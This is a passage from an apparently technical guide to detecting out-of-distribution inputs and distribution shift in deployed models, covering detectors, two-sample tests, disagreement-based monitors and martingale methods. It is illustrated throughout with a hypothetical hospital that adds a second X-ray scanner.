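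Someone has to name the nuisance variable before the weights can be computed, though a rough guess can be enough. Using the outer border of each photograph in place of a recorded background gave comparable results. To help feature-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath also penalise features that predict the nuisance. In the hospital, this could prevent a detector from recognising the second scanner's images, because the make of scanner is a nuisance for diagnosing pneumonia and the penalty would remove information about it from the features. Developers may need different features for detecting new diseases than for detecting new scanners.

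### Weighting the variables that a model uses

Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, deal with irrelevant variables by asking which ones the model relies on. Their method, outPro, is for tables of measurements, such as medical records. It fits a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, and identifies a set $S$ of variables that matter to the predictions, with a weight $w_s$ for each. For a new row $x$, it finds at least 50 training rows that the forest treats as similar and averages the distance to them. One version of the distance is

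$$D(x, x^*) = \sum_{s \in S} w_s \,|x_s - x^*_s|.$$

In simulations where the outcome depended on five of ten variables, outPro had its clearest advantage when the shifts were small. Larger shifts were easier for every method to detect, and the differences narrowed. Lu and Ishwaran then created three kinds of artificial anomalies in 61 standard datasets. Versions of outPro ranked best for two kinds, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked best for the third, which was defined using a Mahalanobis distance.

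These tests favour outPro, because the researchers altered only variables that were good predictors of the outcome. The method is designed to discount changes in other variables, which will reduce false alarms if those variables don't matter. But this can be a problem when the relevant variables are unknown, because a forest can't split on a variable that never varied in training. For example, a column recording the make of scanner would get no weight in a hospital that had only ever owned one make.

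### Density under a generative model

Many generative models can estimate the density $p(x)$ of an input, which gives the score $-\log p(x)$. This score can fail even though it seems closer to the goal than a classifier's confidence, because such models can assign higher density to unrelated images than to their training images, as with the house numbers.

If errors in the estimated density cause such failures, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue, a better model should be a better detector. Some of Li and colleagues' experiments go against this. They trained models of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect small photographs of animals and vehicles. As the models fitted the faces better, detection at first improved and then got worse. In another experiment, they fitted a density to the features of an ImageNet classifier and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with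 a cruder one. Detection steadily improved as the fit got worse. Developers therefore can't choose a detector by how well it fits held-out training data. The results don't refute the explanation, though, because none of these models was close to perfect.

These scores can fail partly because models generalise to inputs unlike their training data. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them. They scored each image by how poorly the model removed noise added to it. With a model trained on ImageNet, the score detected nature photographs as out-of-distribution fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model could often restore a noisy texture accurately despite never having trained on one. Earlier work found that a different type of generative model mainly captured correlations between nearby pixels, which unrelated images can share.

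Even an exact density may be too detailed. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and each breed is equally common within its species, each breed of dog makes up 0.05% of the data and each breed of cat 5%. A model that captured these frequencies would score every dog as 100 times rarer than every cat, which would not help detect a horse. A density over the two species would be more useful, but someone has to decide that species is the right level of detail.

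### Likelihood ratios

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the principled score is a likelihood ratio, which others had introduced as a repair for density-based detection. Since nobody has the true OOD distribution that the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$ requires, a practical version puts a proxy $q$ in its place:

$$S(x) = \log q(x) - \log p(x).$$

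This score measures how much more likely the input is under the proxy than under the training distribution. Anything that makes an image likely under both models, such as large smooth areas, can cancel out. Developers don't need to estimate either density. They can train a classifier to tell training images from an equal number of proxy images, and its odds that an image came from the proxy estimate the ratio of the two densities.

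The choice of proxy matters a great deal. In Li and colleagues' example with training inputs from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and OOD inputs from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, a proxy that is exactly right raises the AUROC from 0.855, the figure for the training density alone, to 0.921. A vague proxy such as $\mathcal{N}(0,9)$ gives

$$S(x) = \tfrac{4}{9}x^2 - \log 3,$$

which ranks inputs in the same order as the training density and so gains nothing. A proxy on the wrong side, $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$, does far worse than guessing.

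The hospital's developers could use X-rays with a simulated brightness curve as the proxy. The score would probably detect a scanner that altered brightness in roughly this way, but could miss one whose images differed only in sharpness or noise.

### Training on chosen outliers

Developers can also use such images to change the classifier itself. In a method called outlier exposure, they collect a set of outliers $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ and train the network to be uncertain about them:

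$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs. In the second, $u$ gives every class the same probability, so the hospital's model would learn to predict 50–50 on an outlier. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The resulting confidence score partly measures whether an input resembles the chosen outliers.

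Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on small photographs in ten classes. The network got better at detecting new classes on most test collections, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographic outliers. But on photographs of familiar classes that were blurred, noisy or from another source, its accuracy fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. Training for uncertainty may therefore suit a hospital that will send every unusual image to a doctor, but it could make the model worse at reading the second scanner's images.

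Adding an extra "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it could not accurately place hamsters and mice there.

### What a flag means in the hospital

Li and colleagues' figures are for photographs, but an FPR@95 of 60% is a reasonable value for working out what the staff might see. The detector catches 20 of the second scanner's 50 daily images, and the usual 48 or so false alarms bring the total to 68 flags, of which only about 30% are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the share of flags that are right is

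$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR@95})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR@95}) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If the second scanner took only 5 of the 1,000 images, the detector would catch 2 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so 4% of the flags would be right. Staff who checked the flags one by one could easily conclude that the detector was useless, although the rise from about 50 flags a day to 68 might alert them if they pooled the counts.

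The flags would also catch few of the model's mistakes if they were unrelated to whether a reading was correct. At the error rates assumed earlier, the 68 flagged images would include about 13 of the day's 115 misreadings. A confidence score should catch more, because models tend to give lower confidence to readings they get wrong.

### Setting the threshold

The staff can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can handle, instead of using the conventional 95%. If radiologists have time for 19 unnecessary second readings a day, the threshold should accept 98% of the first scanner's images. With a stricter limit on false alarms, the detector will miss more of the second scanner's images.

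Lu and Ishwaran set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data. Held-out images are safer for a neural network, which may have fitted its training images so closely that they score lower than new images from the same scanner. More held-out images make the threshold more accurate. With 1,000, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms will typically give between 3.6% and 6.4%, or 34 to 61 a day.

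*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) recommends using one threshold for every OOD collection in a test, as a real user would have to. It also warns that researchers define FPR@95 in two opposite ways. Some count OOD inputs as the positives, set the threshold to flag 95% of them, and report the share of normal inputs that are also flagged. That threshold depends on the OOD collection, so the hospital could not have set it in advance.

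### Testing on shifts that played no part in tuning

Researchers often use OOD images to tune a detector's constants or fit its weights, then test it on different images from the same OOD collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, point out that a detector can pass this test by learning to recognise that collection. They compared it with a stricter test in which they fitted the detector on some OOD collections and tested it on another. They used 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives average AUROCs.

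| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, unseen collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| A linear classifier on the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier looked excellent in the usual test but did worse than an untuned score in the strict one. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, a common practice, did not inflate the results this way.

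These results also affect how to read Li and colleagues' upper bound. Their linear classifier was trained and tested on the same OOD collection, so some of its advantage over ordinary detectors may have come from recognising the collection. The gap between them probably overstates how much a better general-purpose score could gain. The classifier's remaining errors matter more because it made them despite this help.

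The hospital's developers could prepare several shifted sets, such as darkened images, X-rays from another hospital and X-rays from another manufacturer's machine. They could use the darkened images to choose one constant and held-out images from the first scanner to fix the threshold before testing the detector on the other sets. They should report each result separately, because a good average can hide a shift that the detector misses entirely.

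They also need to check what the detector treats as normal. Balachandran tested a detector with memos as the supposedly unfamiliar type of document and found an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. The hospital could make the same mistake if nobody knows that a second scanner has arrived. Reference images collected last month may already include some from that scanner, and the detector will then tend to accept the rest of its images.

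## Testing batches of inputs for a shift

In the hypothetical hospital, the weak detector flags 5% of the first scanner's images and 40% of the second's. Most of its flags are false alarms, but the daily count is better evidence of a shift than any single flag. The staff can expect 50 flags per 1,000 images before the second scanner arrives and 67.5 once that scanner takes 50 of the 1,000.

Whether they would notice depends on how much the count varies by chance. Let $f$ be the flag rate on ordinary images, $d$ the flag rate on images from the new source, $\pi$ the new source's share and $n$ the number of images. The rise, measured in standard errors, is

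$$z = \frac{\pi\,(d-f)}{\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}}.$$

With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, so a rise of 1.75 points is about 2.5 standard errors. With 100 images, the same rise is only 0.8 standard errors, and roughly one ordinary batch in five would show a rise that large. The detector is equally weak in both cases, but chance variation shrinks as the batch grows while the expected rise stays the same.

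The formula assumes that the images are independent and that nothing else moves the flag rate. In real hospitals, some patients have several X-rays, and Mondays differ from Sundays. If these effects normally moved the daily rate by a further percentage point, the rise would be only 1.4 times the usual variation. The staff should therefore measure the variation between past days instead of relying on the formula.

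### The reference sample and the window

Comparing flag rates is a simple two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. One set is a reference sample of old inputs, and the other is a window of recent ones. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. The staff raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

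The reference sample needs to come from a period when the model worked well and before any images from the second scanner arrived. It also has to be large. The calculation above treated the old flag rate of 5% as exactly known, but the staff have to estimate it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) derives a condition for this. If $D$ is the size of the shift, $V_1$ the variance of a single reference observation and $n$ the number of them, a test can reach the desired power only if

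$$nD^2 > c^2 V_1,$$

where $c$ depends on the power and the false-alarm rate. If $n$ is too small, no number of new inputs can make up for it.

The same algebra works for a flag rate. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate, $c$ is about 2.8. With $D = 0.0175$ and $V_1 = 0.05 \times 0.95$, the hospital needs more than about 1,200 reference images. If it has only 1,000, no number of new images would give 80% power. About 1,800 new images would be enough with 10,000 reference images.

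A longer window makes small shifts easier to detect but delays the alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally helped two monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, detect when satellite images came from a different collection. *LOTTERY* (2026) develops a test for cases where the reference sample is large but only a handful of new inputs are available.

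### Kernel tests, classifiers and model outputs

The flag rate reduces each image to a yes or a no, which discards a lot of information. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several alternatives. Each used a representation to reduce an image to a few numbers, then applied a test to those numbers.

A kernel test uses a function $k(x,x')$ that is close to 1 for very similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Its statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

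$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are old inputs and $z$ and $z'$ are new ones. If two old images have an average similarity of 0.60, two new ones also 0.60, and an old and a new one 0.55, the result is 0.10. To get a p-value, a program repeatedly shuffles the "old" and "new" labels and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

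Alternatively, developers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new. They train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If it classifies the test inputs more accurately than chance would explain, the distributions differ.

The third option reuses the deployed model. It compares the model's output probabilities on old and new inputs, one class at a time, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. This test finds the largest difference between two samples in the share of values below any given point. With $K$ classes, Rabanser and colleagues required a p-value below $0.05/K$ to report a shift, because running more tests creates more chances of a false alarm.

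They simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes in handwritten digits and small photographs. The table shows how often each test detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kernel test on the output of an untrained compression network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
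| Classifier for old against new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own outputs worked surprisingly well, which is convenient because the hospital already has them. The classifier did badly on small batches because it has to learn the difference from only half of the new images.

All of these tests weaken when only some inputs have changed. With 1,000 new images, the KS tests detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images. The second scanner takes only a twentieth of the images, so the largest possible KS gap is 5 percentage points, even if the two scanners' outputs never overlap. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, the gap must be about 6 points to be significant. The kernel test weakens more because $\text{MMD}^2$ shrinks with the square of the share. A value of 0.10 for the second scanner alone becomes 0.00025 in the mixture.

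Counting flags can work better here because it concentrates on the unusual end of the scores. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends the Anderson–Darling test over KS because it, too, is better at finding differences in the tails of a distribution. But the staff would have to know that the new images lie in a tail. Making every image slightly darker might barely change the flag rate but still be easy to detect with a kernel test.

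### Looking every day

If the staff test every day at the 5% level, they can expect about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. They could divide the 5% among the year's 365 tests, but an alarm would then require a rise of about 3.6 standard errors, and the second scanner typically causes a daily rise of only 2.5.

Testing once a week is better in this case. A week's 7,000 images raise the expected signal to 6.7 standard errors, and 52 tests a year require a threshold of only 3.1. But a sudden, severe failure might go unnoticed for several days. A hospital could run a strict daily test for large changes and a weekly one for small changes, as long as it divides the allowance for false alarms between them.

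### Alarms about harmless changes

With enough data, two-sample tests detect differences too small to matter. A rise in the flag rate from 5.0% to 5.2% is 0.3 standard errors with 1,000 images and 2.9 with 100,000. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

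Rabanser and colleagues found a shift in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was far too large to be chance, but it didn't noticeably reduce the classifier's accuracy. In another experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests correctly detected the shift, but the classifier remained accurate.

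A benign shift can even improve accuracy. If a hospital began to receive more young, healthy patients, its X-rays would become easier to read, but a two-sample test would flag the shift as it would if a scanner broke.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing an observed shift in older data with known labels and measuring the model's accuracy on the result. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, because both can produce the same visible shift but affect the model differently. The method works only if someone can reproduce the change, so it is most useful once staff have some idea of what happened.

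### Models that can be made to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method that trains a second model $g$ to give the right answers on the old training data but different answers from the deployed model $f$ on the new inputs. If the training data firmly determine the answers to the new inputs, $g$ can't differ from $f$ on them without getting worse on the old data. So if $g$ can easily do both, the training data gave little support for $f$'s answers.

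Training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathbf{P}} \ell(g(x),y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\in \mathbf{Q}} \tilde{\ell}(g(x),f(x)), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{Q}|+1}.$$

$\mathbf{P}$ is the labelled training data and $\mathbf{Q}$ is the batch of new inputs. The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong answers, and $\tilde{\ell}$ penalises agreement with $f$. With 50 new inputs, $\lambda$ is 1/51, so disagreeing with $f$ on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right.

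Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with $f$. It then records the share of the batch on which at least one model disagreed with $f$. Because models trained to disagree can do so a little on ordinary data too, Detectron first runs the same procedure on 100 batches of held-out old inputs. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch exceeds 95% of those results. Another version, which usually detects shifts better, compares how uncertain the models' averaged predictions are.

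That version needed few inputs to detect a shift. On tissue images from a different hospital, it detected the shift in 97% of batches of 10, while the best competing test detected it in 42%. On heart-disease records from other hospitals, it detected the shift in 45% of batches of 10, 88% of batches of 20 and all batches of 50.

These results are weaker evidence for the X-ray example than for the tests' own setting. Every input in the new batches came from the shifted source, whereas a batch with ten images from the second scanner would typically include 190 from the first. All three test datasets also had harmful shifts, so the detection rates don't show how often Detectron would raise an alarm for benign ones. And $g$ may disagree with $f$ on an image that $f$ gets right, so disagreement isn't a direct measure of error. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that Detectron can miss harmful shifts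 if the type of model is unsuitable. If every model of that type that fits the old data makes the same mistake on the new data, none will disagree with $f$.

Detectron needs the training data every time it tests a batch, but those data may be unavailable if they are private patient records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this requirement with D3M. They train the model so that its last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single output. D3M draws many sets of outputs from these ranges and finds the set that disagrees most with the model's average outputs. Like Detectron, it compares this disagreement with results from held-out old batches, but it requires no training after release.

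D3M detected the shift in the tissue images in 89% of batches of ten. On the heart-disease records, it detected the shift in 69% of batches of 50 patients on average, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. The comparison with Detectron favours D3M because D3M was allowed to raise false alarms on up to 10% of ordinary batches, while the Detectron figures are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% limit.

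The more useful evidence comes from hospital records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on data from later half-years. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the other tests. In another experiment, they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in older ones. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the other tests. Their theory links disagreement to real deterioration only if the right answer for a given input stays the same and the disagreement is large enough.

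### CALD and the anchor loss

CALD adapts the same idea to TabPFN and to TabICL, a similar model for tables of data. Retraining such a model for each batch would be expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues adjust only its last part, the decoder, for 50 short steps. Each step lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}.$$

The anchor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$ measures the model's errors on the anchor, a small set of old rows with known labels. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}$ falls as the model's answers on the new batch diverge from its original ones.

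CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss ends up unusually low. On an ordinary batch, the model is confident and the new rows resemble the anchor, so pushing the model away from its answers on those rows also worsens its answers on the anchor. On a shifted batch, changing the answers on the new rows interferes less with fitting the anchor, so the anchor loss can fall.

To find out what counts as low, CALD runs the procedure on $K$ batches of old data. It raises an alarm if the new anchor loss falls in the lowest share $\alpha$ of those results. If old and new batches come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most

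$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and the 50 calibration batches in the experiments, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 7%. The bound holds only if all settings are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the main results, for which Nguyen and colleagues chose the size of the training steps using data with known shifts. A fixed step size detected shifts about as well on average, with false-alarm rates close to the bound.

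CALD was tested on batches of 128 inputs from 14 datasets. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and were counted as harmful, and the other seven as benign. The figures below are averages of the published results for each group.

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
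| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| Kernel test | 94% | 17% |

The kernel test flagged almost everything. CALD was clearly better on income records where the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points. It flagged no batches there, while the kernel test and the maximum softmax probability (the model's confidence in its chosen answer) flagged every one. But on bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD flagged at least 98% of batches with either model. Its overall advantage over the maximum softmax probability is modest and depends on using TabICL.

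A theorem explains why the anchor loss should be lower under a shift, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only extreme shifts, so it gives no guarantee for shifts of the size that a hospital would usually meet. They estimated the theorem's condition on ten datasets, and none met it. They then measured the interference between the two goals directly and found less of it on shifted data for nine of the ten datasets, which supports the explanation.

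### Betting on a change

A hospital that monitors continuously needs a limit on the chance of a false alarm that holds however many times it checks the data. Conformal test martingales provide one by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the data have changed.

For each new case, the program computes a score for how strange it is, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the right answer. It then computes a p-value, the share of cases so far with scores at least as high, counting the new case and breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with \$1 and, after each p-value $p$, multiplies the money by

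$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1$ bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Thirteen cases in a row with $p = 0.05$ would turn \$1 into about \$125. If nothing has changed, the probability that the money ever reaches $c$ times the starting amount is at most $1/c$. So if the gambler starts with \$1 and the alarm is set at \$100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the staff look.

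Ordinary martingales also raise alarms on benign shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by weighting the old cases. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, a classifier estimates how much more common each type of input has become, and the program gives old cases of that type more weight. If a new case's score is normal for its type, the main martingale stays low. One test used small photographs, some of them brightened. When the brightening was slight and more than half the images were untouched, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm but the weighted one didn't. When the brightening was severe and 30% were untouched, the weighted one did too.

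WATCH can detect a change in the right answers because its main martingale uses true labels. In three datasets with such a change, it needed an average of 116 to 190 new cases to raise an alarm, while an older method with a comparable guarantee needed 537 to 803. Each case needs a label, though, so a hospital would need a doctor's reading or a reliable later diagnosis for every X-ray.

The false-alarm guarantee also requires that the estimated weights be right and that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier ones, given their values. The second condition would fail if each X-ray tended to resemble the one just before it, as when a patient has several taken in a row. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from earlier versions of their theorem and added it after finding a counterexample with three cases.

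### A few true labels

Labelling every case is often too expensive, but labelling a few may be affordable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from another model. They estimate the monitored model's average loss as

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(f(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),\tilde{y}_i)\big].$$

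Here $\tilde{y}$ is a label from the other model and $y$ is a true label. The first term is the apparent loss on $N$ unlabelled inputs. The second uses $n$ labelled inputs to correct for the other model's mistakes. Suppose the error rate measured against a second X-ray model's labels is 8% on the unlabelled images. On the images that doctors have read, the rate measured against the second model's labels is 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

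The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss since release exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus a tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds regardless of how many times the monitor checks or how good the labelling model is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled inputs are random samples from the same source. A better labelling model shortens the delay before an alarm.

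In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The model's average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor, which used both kinds of data, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800, and one that used no true labels never did. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The extra unlabelled data therefore helped only a little. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is fairly generous.

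Averaging over the whole period since release can also cause a long delay before an alarm. Suppose the hospital's error rate was 10% for 100 days and then rose to 11.5% when the second scanner arrived. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the running average would not pass 11% for another 200 days, even if the staff knew every correct answer. They could start a new average each month, but would then have to divide the allowance for false alarms among the months.

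### Choosing a monitor

The table gives the number of inputs in the experiments. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the experiments differed in their shifts, the share of inputs affected and the false-alarm rates permitted.

| Method | What it assumes | New inputs | New labels | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on outputs | The shift alters the model's output probabilities | 10 to 10,000 | None | Errors made with the usual mix of outputs |
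| Detectron | Right answers stay the same, and training data remain available | 10 to 50 | None | Mistakes that all suitable models share |
| D3M | Right answers stay the same, and the last layer's answers vary enough | 10 to 50 | None | Mistakes that the sampled answers share |
| CALD | Right answers stay the same, and a labelled anchor is available | 128 | None | Shifts that leave the two training goals in conflict |
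| WATCH | Labels arrive, and the estimated weights are accurate | About 116 to 190 after the change | All | Changes that leave the scores looking normal |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Doctors label a random sample | About 2,600 after harm passed the limit | 1 in 16 | Harm confined to a small group |

The hospital could sensibly start with a test on the flag rate or the model's outputs, because this takes almost no extra work. A disagreement monitor is worth adding if benign alarms become a burden and staff can form batches in which most images might be affected, for instance by ward. None of the methods that work without labels can detect a change in diagnostic criteria that does not change the images.

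### A subgroup lost in the average

The size of the affected group matters more than most of these choices. If the second scanner took only 5 of each day's 1,000 images, the expected rise in the flag rate would be a tenth as large. Reaching 2.5 standard errors would then take 100 days of images instead of one. By then the model would have misread about 200 of that scanner's 500 images, compared with 50 at the old error rate.

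Testing many subgroups separately helps if one of them happens to match the affected group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a test for subgroups on which a model's performance has changed, where the user sets the smallest subgroup size that matters. The test's power falls as the affected group gets rarer. A hospital that set the minimum at 10% of patients would be choosing to ignore the second scanner, even at 50 images a day.

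Labeling randomly chosen images has the same dilution problem. At the error rates assumed earlier, a doctor who read all 1,000 images from a day would find about 115 errors, compared with 100 without the shift. The next table compares this with reading fewer, better-chosen images.

| Images that doctors read | Errors at the old rate | Errors now | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 115 | 1.6 |
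| The 68 flagged images | 7 | 13 | 2.4 |
| The second scanner's 50 images | 5 | 20 | 7.1 |

Nobody can pick out the second scanner's images without a record of the scanner, but the staff know which images the detector flagged. Reading those 68 gives stronger evidence than reading all 1,000, provided flagged images were no harder than others before the change. If they were harder, the staff should compare the 68 with flagged images from the reference period, which doctors would also have to read.

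Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest using the classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones to choose which inputs to label. They label those it most confidently classifies as new and check the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful from benign shifts using labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Accuracy on the selected inputs isn't an estimate of accuracy on the whole batch, so a bad result should lead to more labelling before anyone withdraws the model.

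It therefore makes sense for the hospital's doctors to label the flagged images after an alarm, because the decision to keep using the model depends on whether it makes more errors on them than before. Between alarms, they should label a small random sample every week, since the right answers may change without ever causing an alarm. Some users of models can't get labels this quickly. According to Solozobov, investigators may take 30 to 180 days to establish whether a payment was fraudulent, and lenders may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a consumer loan was repaid.

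## Finding out which variable changed

When a two-sample test detects a change, the staff of the hypothetical hospital learn that recent X-rays differ from older ones, but not how. They can't choose a remedy yet, because a new scanner and an outbreak of pneumonia require different responses. Several programs can compare two sets of inputs and describe the difference in words. But a description can be true of the new inputs and have nothing to do with the model's errors, so the staff need to test it before acting on it.

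What such a program can find depends on which sets of images it compares. The second scanner took only 5% of a day's images but about 30% of the 68 that the detector flagged, so it is better to start with the flagged images than with the whole day's. The staff should compare them with flagged images from before the shift. Flagged images have always included rare deformities and badly positioned patients, so a comparison with ordinary old images would mostly find those.

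### More disease or different images

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta et al., 2024) describes a program that distinguishes a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images. The program first uses the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease has become. Suppose 10% of the old images showed pneumonia and the estimate for the new ones is 15%. The program then draws a sample of old images in which 15% show pneumonia and compares its features with those of the new images. If the features no longer differ, the increase in pneumonia explains the alarm. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. In that case the program also compares the model's outputs on the two sets, and if these differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports both kinds of change.

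Recalibrating the model's outputs can correct for pneumonia becoming more common, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it can do serious damage if the images have changed instead. They also found that tests on outputs alone often miss changes in the images. With 250 mammography exams, an output test detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

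The program can still confuse the two causes, because a new scanner may shift the model's outputs much as more disease would. It would then overestimate how common pneumonia had become, and might report both changes when only the scanner was new. Even from a correct result, the staff learn only what kind of shift occurred, not which variable changed.

### Descriptions from samples and captions

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used a language model to propose names for the variable that changed. They gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two sets and asked it to complete a sentence about how the sets differed. They repeated this with other samples to get 60 candidate descriptions. Because a description of ten texts may not hold for thousands, a second model checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one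 from each set, by judging which text fitted the description better. They kept the five candidates for which the model most often chose the text from the set being described.

People had already described the difference between the two sets in all 54 test pairs. For 41 pairs (76%), at least one of the program's five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as a human one. For another seven, the best description named something that was only correlated with the true difference, as "people need shelter" would be for texts about an earthquake. A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), extended the method to searches with a stated goal.

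*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a program that describes in words how two sets of images differ. One model writes captions for 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same feature space, then scores how well each image matches each proposal. VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the two sets. On the hardest pairs of sets, the top proposal was right 61% of the time, and at least one of the top five was right 80% of the time.

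In those tests, every image in a set had the property that distinguished the set. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between sets, the accuracy of the top proposal fell from 63% to 49%. The difference would be much harder to find in a day's images at the hospital. A random sample of 20 would contain one image from the second scanner on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample of 20 flagged images would contain about six from that scanner.

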